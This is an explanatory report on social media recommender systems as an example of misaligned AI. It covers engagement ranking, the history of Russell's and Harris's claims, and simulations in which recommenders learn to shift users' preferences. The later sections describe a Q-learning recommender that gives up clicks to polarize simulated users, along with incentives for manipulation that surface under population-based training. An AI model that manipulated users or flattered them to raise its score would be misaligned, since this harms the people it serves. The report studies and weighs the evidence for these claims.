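# Recommender Systems as an Example of Misaligned AI: The Predictions and the Evidence

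## How recommender systems choose what people see

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user out of a very large number and puts them in order. YouTube uses one to choose the videos on its home page, and Facebook uses one to choose the posts in a feed. Since about 2019, writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people actually have for them) have used social media feeds as their standard real-world example of an AI system that harms people by pursuing the wrong goal. The questions for this report are whether that account is accurate and, if only parts of it are, what follows for AI systems far more capable than a feed. Answering them requires knowing how recommender systems work.

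### Three kinds of feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) distinguishes three models of how a post reaches people. In a subscription feed, users see what the accounts they follow post. In a network feed, they also see what those accounts reshare, so a post can spread from person to person well beyond its author's followers. Twitter worked almost purely this way until 2016. In an algorithmic feed, the software shows each user the posts that user seems most likely to respond to, and which accounts the user follows matters little or not at all. TikTok's For You page is a familiar example.

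Real platforms mix the three. Even where users choose which accounts to follow, software usually ranks the posts, and the ranking matters because few people scroll to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds.

Researchers often compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The comparison is useful, but chronological order is not a neutral baseline, because it gives more attention to accounts that post often. Narayanan adds that accounts with a large reach tend to gain more reach in a chronological feed, as they do in a ranked one.

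### From millions of posts to one screen

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual design from company blogs, engineers' papers and leaked documents. Automated moderation filters first remove forbidden material or mark it to be ranked lower. A step called candidate generation then reduces what remains, possibly millions of items, to about 500. On a feed built around followed accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. On other feeds, a smaller, faster version of the main model selects the candidates, because running the full model on everything would take too long. The main model then scores each candidate, and the software sorts them by score.

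Scoring treats every post separately, so if a political story is making people furious, ten posts about it may all score well and fill the screen. A re-ranking step then spreads out posts on the same topic or from the same author. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), platforms have a commercial reason to do this, because a repetitive feed may hold attention today but wear people out over the long term.

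This multistage design was still the common one in industry in August 2026, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a paper from the Russian company Yandex. That may change, since a single generative model replaced a pipeline with more than 15 candidate generators in a live test at Yandex Music. The Chinese company Tencent describes the same goal in *TGR* (2026), though the ranking component in that paper still produces one score per item.

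Scoring is the contentious stage. For each candidate post, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. These actions, and others that a platform can count, such as clicks and watch time, are called engagement. Engineers train the models on records of past behavior, solely to make accurate predictions. Narayanan explains that the models in effect estimate how similar users responded to similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of more than half a million videos. Predictions about how one person will respond to one post are still rough. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

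The software then combines the probabilities into a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is a weight for how much the platform values that action. X (2026), formerly Twitter, gives a formula of this form in the documentation for its For You feed, with predictions for fifteen actions.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the weights. A user has two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photo and an argument about a parking ban. The user is more likely to like the photo and more likely to comment on the argument. A like has a weight of 1.

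| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Parking quarrel | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With a comment weight of 2, the photo ranks first. Raising the weight to 5 puts the quarrel first. (At a weight of 3, both posts score 0.13.) The user, the posts and the predictions stay the same; only somebody's view of what a comment is worth has changed. Weights can also be negative. If the model predicts a 0.5% chance that the user will hide the quarrel, and hiding carries a weight of −20, the quarrel's score falls by 0.10, which puts it back below the photo.

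Thorburn and colleagues describe how platforms set these weights. Some personalize them, and some use software to search for the weights that most increase another measure, such as how many users return. Engineers also have to revise the weights when the app changes. A bigger like button, for example, brings more likes and makes each one less informative. On every real platform, the sum also includes terms for things other than engagement, such as one that lowers the score of probable low-quality news.

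### Engagement as a stand-in

A company wants revenue and users who return, and perhaps some civic good as well. But it cannot use those goals to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on next year's revenue. It ranks posts by engagement instead because, as Narayanan points out, the platform gets feedback within seconds on every post it shows, including whether the user scrolled past. Engagement is thus a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that engineers train a system to raise in place of what its designers or users care about.

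Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that people reply to posts because they are angry, click on things to find out what they are, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. A count of engagement does not distinguish these actions from those of someone who is glad to have seen the post. Engagement is still some evidence of value, and an explicit like is better evidence than a click, which is one reason to give different actions different weights.

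The claim that "the platform maximizes engagement" is also vaguer than it looks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and distinguishes four levels of company objectives. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. The second is the targets a team works toward over six to twelve months, and the third is the figures engineers check in a trial of a week or two before they launch a change. The lowest is the predictions inside the ranking formula. A company might rank by predicted clicks but judge every change to the formula by retention, meaning whether people keep using the platform. Critics and defenders of a feed can misunderstand each other if they have different levels in mind.

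*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes the recommender alignment problem as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. A feed is misaligned to the extent that its highest-scoring ordering differs from the one that would serve those goals. These goals can conflict. A feed that keeps people up until two in the morning may meet its owner's revenue target, so calling it misaligned means putting the goals of users or society first. Misalignment in this sense does not require malicious or sophisticated software, since one badly chosen weight in a sorting rule can cause it.

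### Looking one step ahead, or many

Alignment researchers often make the bolder claim that feed algorithms learn to change the people who use them. Whether a system could do that depends a good deal on how far ahead it is trained to look. Myopic ranking chooses the next item to maximize the expected value of r₀, the engagement that item brings, without regard to its effect on later behavior. Long-horizon optimization chooses items to maximize the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the engagement from the item after that, and so on, and H is how many steps ahead the system looks. Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts to maximize their total.

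Suppose a user will watch five minutes of a familiar kind of video every day. An unfamiliar kind would get only two minutes today, but it would give the user a new taste worth six minutes on every later day. Over n days, the familiar kind gets 5n minutes and the unfamiliar kind gets 6n − 4, so the unfamiliar kind is ahead from the fifth day on. A myopic ranker, which counts only today's minutes, would show the familiar video, while a long-horizon system would show the unfamiliar one because it changes the user's tastes. The arithmetic is the same whether the new taste is for chess or for conspiracy theories. A change in what a user wants or believes is called a preference shift if the system's choices cause it.

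Recommender systems have traditionally optimized for immediate engagement, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes optimizing for long-term engagement as a growing trend. Companies have a commercial reason to make this change, since a system that maximizes clicks now may reduce later revenue. However, *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that reinforcement learning needs more user interactions when it optimizes over a longer period.

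A myopic recommender can still do harm. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline attracts clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so optimizing over a longer horizon would discourage it. Some systems are also hard to classify as myopic or long-horizon. A ranker may choose one video at a time but score each by the watch time it predicts for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a ranker on data from its own recommendations, it should in theory end up behaving as if it had been trained with reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes accurate predictions and a much simplified platform, and they leave open how far real conditions weaken the result.

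### How researchers measure an effect on people

Much of the worry about feeds concerns politics, where researchers most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the opposing one. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. The gap can shrink because people warm to their opponents or because they sour on their own side, so careful studies report both ratings. The gap does not directly measure disagreement about policy, since two people can agree on taxes and still loathe each other's party.

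Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people ordinarily differ on the measure. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points in some sample, and a new feed narrows it by 2.5 points on average, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. On a bell-shaped distribution, that moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Few people would notice such a change in a friend, but whether it matters across a country of many millions is a separate judgment.

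Establishing cause is harder. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of a feed dislike the other party more than light users do. The feed may have increased their dislike, angry partisans may spend more time there, or an interest in politics may drive both. Recommenders make these explanations especially hard to separate because they respond to their users. A partisan's clicks bring partisan posts, which bring more clicks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review by specialists from several disciplines, lists the difficulty of separating the recommender's effects from the user's among the field's basic obstacles.

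If people are randomly assigned to one of two feeds, the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feed. Platforms run such experiments constantly and call them A/B tests. By the usual statistical conventions, a simple comparison needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 39,000 to detect one of 0.02. A small experiment that finds no difference therefore rules out only large effects.

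Platforms sometimes keep some users on a "chronological" feed for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues note that this feed typically retains some quality filters and diversity rules, while the ordinary feed uses much besides predicted engagement. The comparison is therefore between two whole products and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

A/B tests also miss some effects entirely, because they assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose a ranking formula rewards insults, and politicians notice and become ruder. Everyone then sees ruder politicians, including users whose feeds were never ranked by engagement and people who have no account. Both groups may become equally polarized, and the experiment will then show no difference. Narayanan concludes that even a test lasting years would not detect such collective harms. Claims about whole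 societies therefore need other kinds of evidence.

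## How feeds became a standard example of misaligned AI

Critics of social media attacked feed algorithms before alignment researchers took up the subject. In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that after watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube, she was recommended white supremacist ones. Videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. Tufekci argued that people are drawn to something more extreme than what they started with, and that the software had in effect learned this. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, told reporters the same year that the company had put watch time ahead of everything else. Chaslot had also written a program that followed the recommendations from video to video and recorded where they led.

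Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, complained more broadly that apps win people's attention by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris traces this public work to a 2017 appearance on the television program *60 Minutes*. In 2018 Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue.

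This evidence was suggestive, but it consisted of one viewer's experience, one program's clicks and the testimony of former employees. It could not show how the recommendations affected ordinary viewers, who might have ignored them.

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, brought the complaint to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and effort do the most good. They argued that Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter tune their systems to poor proxies for what users care about, such as clicks and time spent. They called the resulting software "extremely addictive" and listed side effects including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization.

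They worked on recommenders mainly because they expected these systems to share technical problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). For example, both have to learn what people value from limited feedback. Recommenders already had billions of users, so researchers could test solutions in these systems and quickly learn which ones failed.

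Vendrov and Nixon also estimated how much good better recommendations could do. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on these services, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov added a note expressing "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". They also guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem. They saw a risk that aligned feeds would give the public false confidence in AI generally.

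An engineer on Netflix's recommender replied that it was unclear what "aligned" meant in practice. The engineer argued that people would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions, regardless of how long people watch, so in theory it does well only if people find the service worth paying for. Another reader, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, doubted that people would prefer a recommender's choices to random ones, but neither had a measurement that could settle the matter.

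### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the example comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell's larger target is the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something that people care about, a powerful machine may sacrifice it. Russell offers social media as a case where this has already happened. The argument runs as follows:

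1. Engineers typically design feed algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of them.
2. The obvious way to do that is to show people what they already like, but a better way exists.
3. The better way is to change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable.
4. A platform can send predictable users items that they will probably click on, and so earn more from them.
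5. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
6. The algorithm therefore learns to alter the user's mind, as any rational entity learns to alter its environment to get more reward.
7. The consequences include a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

Russell then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

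A feed can get more clicks from users whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose two users would each click on 30% of political posts in an even mix of left and right. The first has mixed views and clicks on 30% of posts from either side. The second is a partisan who clicks on 60% of one side's posts and none of the other's. The first user will click on about 30 of 100 posts whichever side they come from. The partisan will click on 60 if the feed shows only posts from the side they favor. Turning the first user into the second would double the clicks, even though the user's average interest in political posts stays the same.

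A passion for steam trains would serve the platform as well as extremism would. The argument doesn't involve extremism until step 5, which is an empirical claim about people. Step 6 is an empirical claim about software. It is a demanding claim because it requires either long-horizon optimization or a training process that ends up working like it.

Russell uses "agent" for anything that acts on what it perceives, so Step 6 does not require the software to have intentions. In *What is AI?*, a June 2022 World Economic Forum interview, he counts even a thermostat as an agent.

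*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, brought a similar picture to a mass audience. Harris is its central figure, and Chaslot also appears. In its dramatized scenes, one actor plays three versions of an algorithm, which work in a control room to keep a teenage boy on his phone while he drifts into an extremist movement. The film portrays the software as making plans to manipulate one particular boy, which is very different from how platforms have described their ranking models.

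### The dispute over evidence in 2021

Zach Freitas-Groff, who had read Russell's book, asked other effective altruists in 2021 whether anyone had evidence that recommender systems change people to make their behavior more predictable. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do this, but was surprised by the idea that existing systems were doing it. Making a person's behavior more predictable is hard, and any gain from it would probably be small compared with the noise in the data and the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway.

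Freitas-Groff also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information. A recommendation might introduce someone to a channel they would always have enjoyed, and they would then click on its next ten videos. This makes them more predictable without changing their preferences.

One reply cited a paper on Facebook's experiments with using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Such a system could, in theory, have an incentive to change users' preferences if the data it acted on depended on those preferences. But the paper did not make clear whether a myopic method would have done just as well.

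Another reply argued that if years of partisan cable news can make people more extreme, software that steers people to such outlets might do the same. Freitas-Groff answered that the evidence about television was mostly anecdotal. Freitas-Groff also argued that a recommender would have to steer a person repeatedly to change them, and that the clicks it collected along the way should affect its score far more than the eventual change.

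The most useful exchange was about whether it matters what the algorithm "intends". One contributor thought it didn't, because training selects whichever model scores best, and a model might score well by changing users. Another asked whether training would still produce a system that showed people as much extreme political content if that content did not make them more predictable. This contributor guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks right away. If that guess is correct, Russell's mechanism does not explain why extreme content appears in feeds, even if the content is plentiful and does real damage.

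Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, checked the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had cited to support their list of harms. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third was a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, whose findings might apply as much to email as to recommenders. Shah was not convinced either way that recommenders were a major problem.

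Shah was not convinced by Harris's arguments either. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out to Harris that WhatsApp has had terrible effects despite having neither advertising nor a recommender, which suggested that something else might be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, but seemed to treat this as support for the case against recommenders. Shah also rejected the idea that companies prove their critics right when they change their products, since public anger would force changes either way.

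Shah found a different explanation more plausible: people now see the other side's worst behavior picked from hundreds of millions of people, instead of from thousands as before. That could happen on any large network, with or without engagement ranking. Shah offered this as armchair speculation too, and held that even mediocre data should outweigh such a theory. One reader objected that companies had every incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learning that kept users on their platforms, which the reader thought was reason enough to worry and Shah considered a reason to investigate.

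Vendrov conceded the point about evidence. On October 18, 2021, the essay gained a correction stating that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". Vendrov still thought that some changes, such as ranking by what users value after deliberation, would be good even if feeds were doing no particular harm. Shah was doubtful here as well. A system trained on too few such judgments might recommend something awful that its training data did not cover. People might judge too sternly, strip out all the mindless fun and then stop using the product. (Shah also argued that recommenders differ in kind from the systems that alignment research worries about.)

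Shah's criticisms show that influential writers had relied on poor sources, but not that feeds are harmless, which Shah never claimed. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a review by experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, also found the evidence inadequate but took the concern more seriously. Some of the studies it covered reported significant harmful effects, some small ones and some none. The review attributed these mixed results to the studies' methods. Nearly all researchers had worked from outside the companies with public data, and none of the methods available to them properly tested what the recommender caused.

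They proposed using the A/B tests that companies already run to measure both users' engagement and how their attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist material changed. Governments would learn about the algorithm's effects, while its code and users' personal data stayed private. They chose New Zealand as the test case, and its government had invited one company to take part. No results appear to have been published. Meta had already run large experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election, but the first results came out only in 2023.

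### The example outlives the doubts

Russell was a member of the project that produced this proposal. In their November 2021 report, Knott and colleagues wrote that governments did not yet know enough about what recommenders do to people. On December 1, the BBC broadcast the first of Russell's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), he was the first computer scientist chosen to give them. There he presented the manipulation of users as fact. The New Statesman (2021) reported that he said feed algorithms had more power over what people take in than any dictator in history, and that he repeated the argument about predictability.

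Feeds were an especially useful example in the lectures because they were real, and listeners probably had one on their phones. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a summary of the series, uses feeds to illustrate the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective, alongside two imaginary cases. In one, a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge considers the cat as food. In the other, an AI system reverses the acidification of the oceans by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

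The example did not depend on superintelligence either. Davis (2021), in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, reported Russell's view that a machine could pose a serious risk without outdoing humans at everything, and that with social media this was "unfolding now". In the lectures, the crudeness of the software was part of the warning. Computing's *Social media* quotes Russell as saying that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively. That inference assumes that the simple algorithms have already manipulated people.

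Russell was more cautious in the World Economic Forum interview of June 2022. Asked whether algorithms were destroying society, Russell replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because companies keep the data to themselves. Russell still said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people, but now added "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which Russell co-wrote, presents one such model.

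The argument had also changed slightly and no longer relied on extremists being unusually predictable. In this version, the feed sends people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to whatever it will send next. Russell also gave humans a larger role, saying that the disinformation industry had hijacked the algorithms' power to change people. Russell was less cautious in a later written statement to US senators, which listed manipulation by recommender systems among the risks from existing AI that researchers had "studied extensively".

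After the release of ChatGPT, people also began using the example to warn about generative AI. In a 2023 talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Aza Raskin, another co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity had lost, and systems that generate text and images as the second. They used the feed mainly as a precedent for companies competing for attention and releasing products before anyone understands their effects. Harris later told GZERO World, sarcastically, that people had clearly learned all the lessons of social media and were now applying the same wisdom to AI.

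By 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was using the example too. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* defines solving alignment as getting AI systems to act toward what people collectively want over the long term, and gives social media feeds as "an example of misaligned AI". Altman writes that the algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling and understand their short-term preferences, but do so by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. Nearly 600,000 people read the essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

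Altman's claim is much narrower than Russell's. It requires only that people have two sets of preferences and that the feed serves the wrong one. It does not require the feed to change anyone, and it does not involve extremism. Despite this diagnosis, OpenAI launched Sora, a social media app for AI-generated video, in the fall of 2025, while expressing concern about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*).

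Chatbots have since partly replaced feeds as the standard example of misaligned AI. In The Nation's *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media’s Harms* (2025), the journalist Nitasha Tiku discusses how AI companies pursue engagement at their users' expense. The newsletter jasmi.news quotes a post in which Altman calls algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", and concludes that sycophancy was inevitable. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. These writers use feeds as an earlier case that explains chatbots, but others no longer need the comparison. In a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Harris and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discussed AI models that have goals of their own at odds with what people need, and the episode's description said that this was already happening.

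Russell's public warnings have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning about the race between AI companies and the risk of human extinction. He does not appear to have withdrawn or revised his argument about feeds, and researchers still study the gap it identified. In August 2026, Myers described work at Stanford University that compares what X's algorithm amplifies with what its users value.

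### Six predictions

People who call feeds misaligned AI are therefore making different claims. Altman's is about what users want, Tufekci's is about what YouTube recommends, Russell's is about what the software has learned to do, and Harris and Raskin's is about whole societies. Each claim needs its own evidence, so the example is easier to assess as six separate predictions.

| Prediction | What it claims |
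|---|---|
| 1. Proxy failure | Ranking by engagement serves people things that they would not choose on reflection. |
| 2. Amplification | Ranking by engagement promotes hostile or extreme content. |
| 3. Attitude change | The feed alters what users think or want. |
| 4. Polarization | The feed drives users toward political extremes or mutual hostility. |
| 5. Learned manipulation | The system does this because changing users raises its later score. |
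| 6. Society-wide harm | Feeds damage the politics or social life of whole countries. |

The order roughly follows Russell's story, but any of these can be true while the next is false. Someone who meant to look at a feed for five minutes and watched cake decorating for an hour has experienced proxy failure without seeing anything hostile or extreme. Similarly, amplification may fill the top of a feed with insults that readers scroll past or enjoy without changing their opinions.

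Attitudes can also change without polarization. A month of local crime stories might convince people on both the left and the right that the streets are dangerous, and the two sides would be no further apart.

The thought experiment from 2021 distinguishes polarization from learned manipulation. A myopic ranker might show angry posts because they get clicks today, and its users might come to hate each other as a side effect. If that hatred eventually made people use the app less, a system that had learned to manipulate its users to raise its later score would have reason to stop showing those posts. The myopic ranker would keep showing them as long as they still got more clicks than the alternatives.

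A recommender system could manipulate its users without harming society. A music service might learn that gently steering customers toward ambient playlists for two weeks gets them to leave the music on all day. It would have changed their tastes to raise its own score, but without making democracy worse. A feed can also harm society without changing its users' minds. If newspapers stop covering the town council because those stories rank badly, the council goes unwatched.

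Russell's argument is especially interesting for AI alignment because it predicts that recommender systems will learn to manipulate users. This is also his hardest prediction to check from outside, because an angry post looks the same whether the system chose it to get the next click or to change the user.

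## Formal models and simulations of preference manipulation

Learned manipulation is easier to check for in a simulation than on a real platform, because researchers write the rules for how users change and can repeat the training with those rules switched off. Simulations can therefore show when manipulation would raise a system's score and whether ordinary training methods would produce it. They are much weaker evidence about real people, because simulated users change only in ways researchers programmed.

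### When changing the user pays

Suppose a feed shows a user either a moderate item or an extreme one each time the user opens it. The user clicks on the moderate item with probability 0.30, and seeing it doesn't change the user's preferences. The user clicks on the extreme item with probability 0.20, but each showing has a 5% chance of converting the user, who from then on clicks on extreme items with probability 0.50.

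Always showing the moderate item yields an expected 0.30T clicks over T showings. If the feed always shows the extreme item instead, the user is still unconverted at showing t with probability 0.95ᵗ⁻¹, and an unconverted user gives 0.30 fewer expected clicks per showing than a converted one. The expected shortfall over T showings is 6(1 − 0.95ᵀ), so the expected total is 0.50T − 6(1 − 0.95ᵀ).

| Showings (T) | Clicks, always moderate | Clicks, always extreme |
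|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 18 | 5.40 | 5.38 |
| 19 | 5.70 | 5.76 |
| 100 | 30.00 | 44.04 |

Extreme wins from T = 19 on. A myopic ranker never chooses it, because it compares 0.30 with 0.20 afresh each time.

A long-horizon system that could detect a conversion at once would start showing the extreme item even when fewer showings lay ahead. Showing it to an unconverted user loses 0.10 clicks now but has a 5% chance of converting the user, which would add 0.20 clicks to every later showing. This raises the expected total whenever more than ten showings are still to come. Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a click for each step it lies in the future. If the showings go on indefinitely, trying to convert the user raises the expected discounted total when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Two of the simulations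 described below used 0.99 and 0.999.

If the extreme item's first click rate is raised from 0.20 to 0.35 with nothing else changed, the myopic ranker shows that item, since 0.35 beats 0.30. After 20 showings it has converted about 64% of its users. The ranker has not learned to manipulate, and it would show the same item even if conversion were impossible. A long-horizon system would show the same item to the same users, with the same result.

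Drift in users alone therefore does not show which mechanism caused it. Evidence of learned manipulation has to be more specific, for example that the system gave up immediate clicks for later ones, as it must when the first click rate is 0.20, or that it would have chosen differently for users who could not change.

### The incentive and its conditions

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test. It uses a diagram of the system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow wherever one of these affects another. If a path of arrows runs from the decision through some variable to the reward, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on that variable, meaning that controlling it could help the system get reward. In a feed that maximizes clicks, content affects the user's opinions and those opinions affect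 later clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), states the conditions in words: the content must influence the user's opinion, and the changed opinion must influence the system's objective. Whether both conditions hold on real platforms is an empirical question.

Engineers can try to prevent the second condition from holding. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the user's actual clicks. In the example above, this model would always rate the extreme item at 0.20, so the system would keep recommending the moderate item no matter how far ahead it planned.

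This remedy has at least three difficulties. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that the model would go out of date, so someone who became interested in politics on their own would still be shown very little of it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a subtler problem. Engineers usually build a click model from past users' behavior, so if people began to respond differently to recommended content, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's choices. On one plausible reading, the system would then still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The 2020 paper adds that removing the incentive to influence one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. For instance, if people's moods and opinions tend to change together, a system with an incentive to change moods may also change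 opinions.

An incentive on a diagram is also only a possibility. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish several stages between an incentive existing and a system acting on it. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. It is pursued only if the learner actually engages in the behavior. In the worked example with the 0.20 click rate, the incentive to convert users is present, but myopic ranking hides it.

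### Incentives that come out of hiding

Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably myopia hides an incentive from a learner, beginning with a game simple enough to rule out other explanations for the result. The learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one. Compared with cooperating, defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next by a full point. A learner that considers only the current round should always defect.

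Ordinary myopic learners did not cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often came to cooperate, because selection favored copies that were doing well, and these tended to be the ones that had cooperated in the previous round.

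Even without that step, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes failed the test. The researchers set its discount factor to zero so that it would ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because its recent choices resembled its current ones, it overestimated the reward from cooperating. Engineers therefore can't assume that a system set to ignore future rewards will behave as if it does.

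Their second environment was a toy news feed in which a small neural network predicted which type of article each type of user would click on. The researchers programmed users to become more interested in a topic each time the feed put it first, and each type of user to visit more often the more it liked the top article. Users were therefore bound to change, and the experiment tested whether the training method would make them change more.

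In 20 matched trials, each with a population of 20 networks, population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the effect. The paper also tests a remedy that moves each learner from one environment to another, so that it does not benefit from the changes it has made. This worked well in the small game and poorly in the feed. The paper notes that the same problem can arise whenever human feedback trains a system, as it now does with chatbots.

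Some of the drift in this feed did not depend on the recommender's incentives. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same simulation but trained the recommender in a way that gave it no incentive to control its users' tastes. The drift slowed but did not stop, because simulated users change faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender often shows people the same topics. The 0.35 version of the worked example shows the same effect using arithmetic instead of a neural network.

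### A system that learns to polarize

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans comes closest to Russell's story. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The recommender has to infer these probabilities from clicks.

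The researchers programmed partisan users to react against the other side's posts. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by some factor, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, while centrists do not change.

If the factor were 1.2, four right-wing posts would bring the strong left user to the ceiling. Those posts would get only 0.4 clicks, but the remaining 26 showings could then get 19.5, for a total of about 20. If the user did not change, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks.

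A Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999 learned to make left-wing and right-wing users more extreme and then collect their clicks. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which allowed it to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on those. By the second half these users were more left-wing, and the system collected their clicks on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It treated four kinds of user that were absent from its training the same way.

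This is learned manipulation in the full sense, because the system gave up clicks to change people. It is less clear whether it gained much by doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and the rule earned similar rewards. They find this more concerning, since the system repeatedly settled on manipulation when a harmless policy would have done about as well. But the crude rule isn't entirely harmless here, because about three of its ten random posts come from the other side, so it also polarizes partisans by accident.

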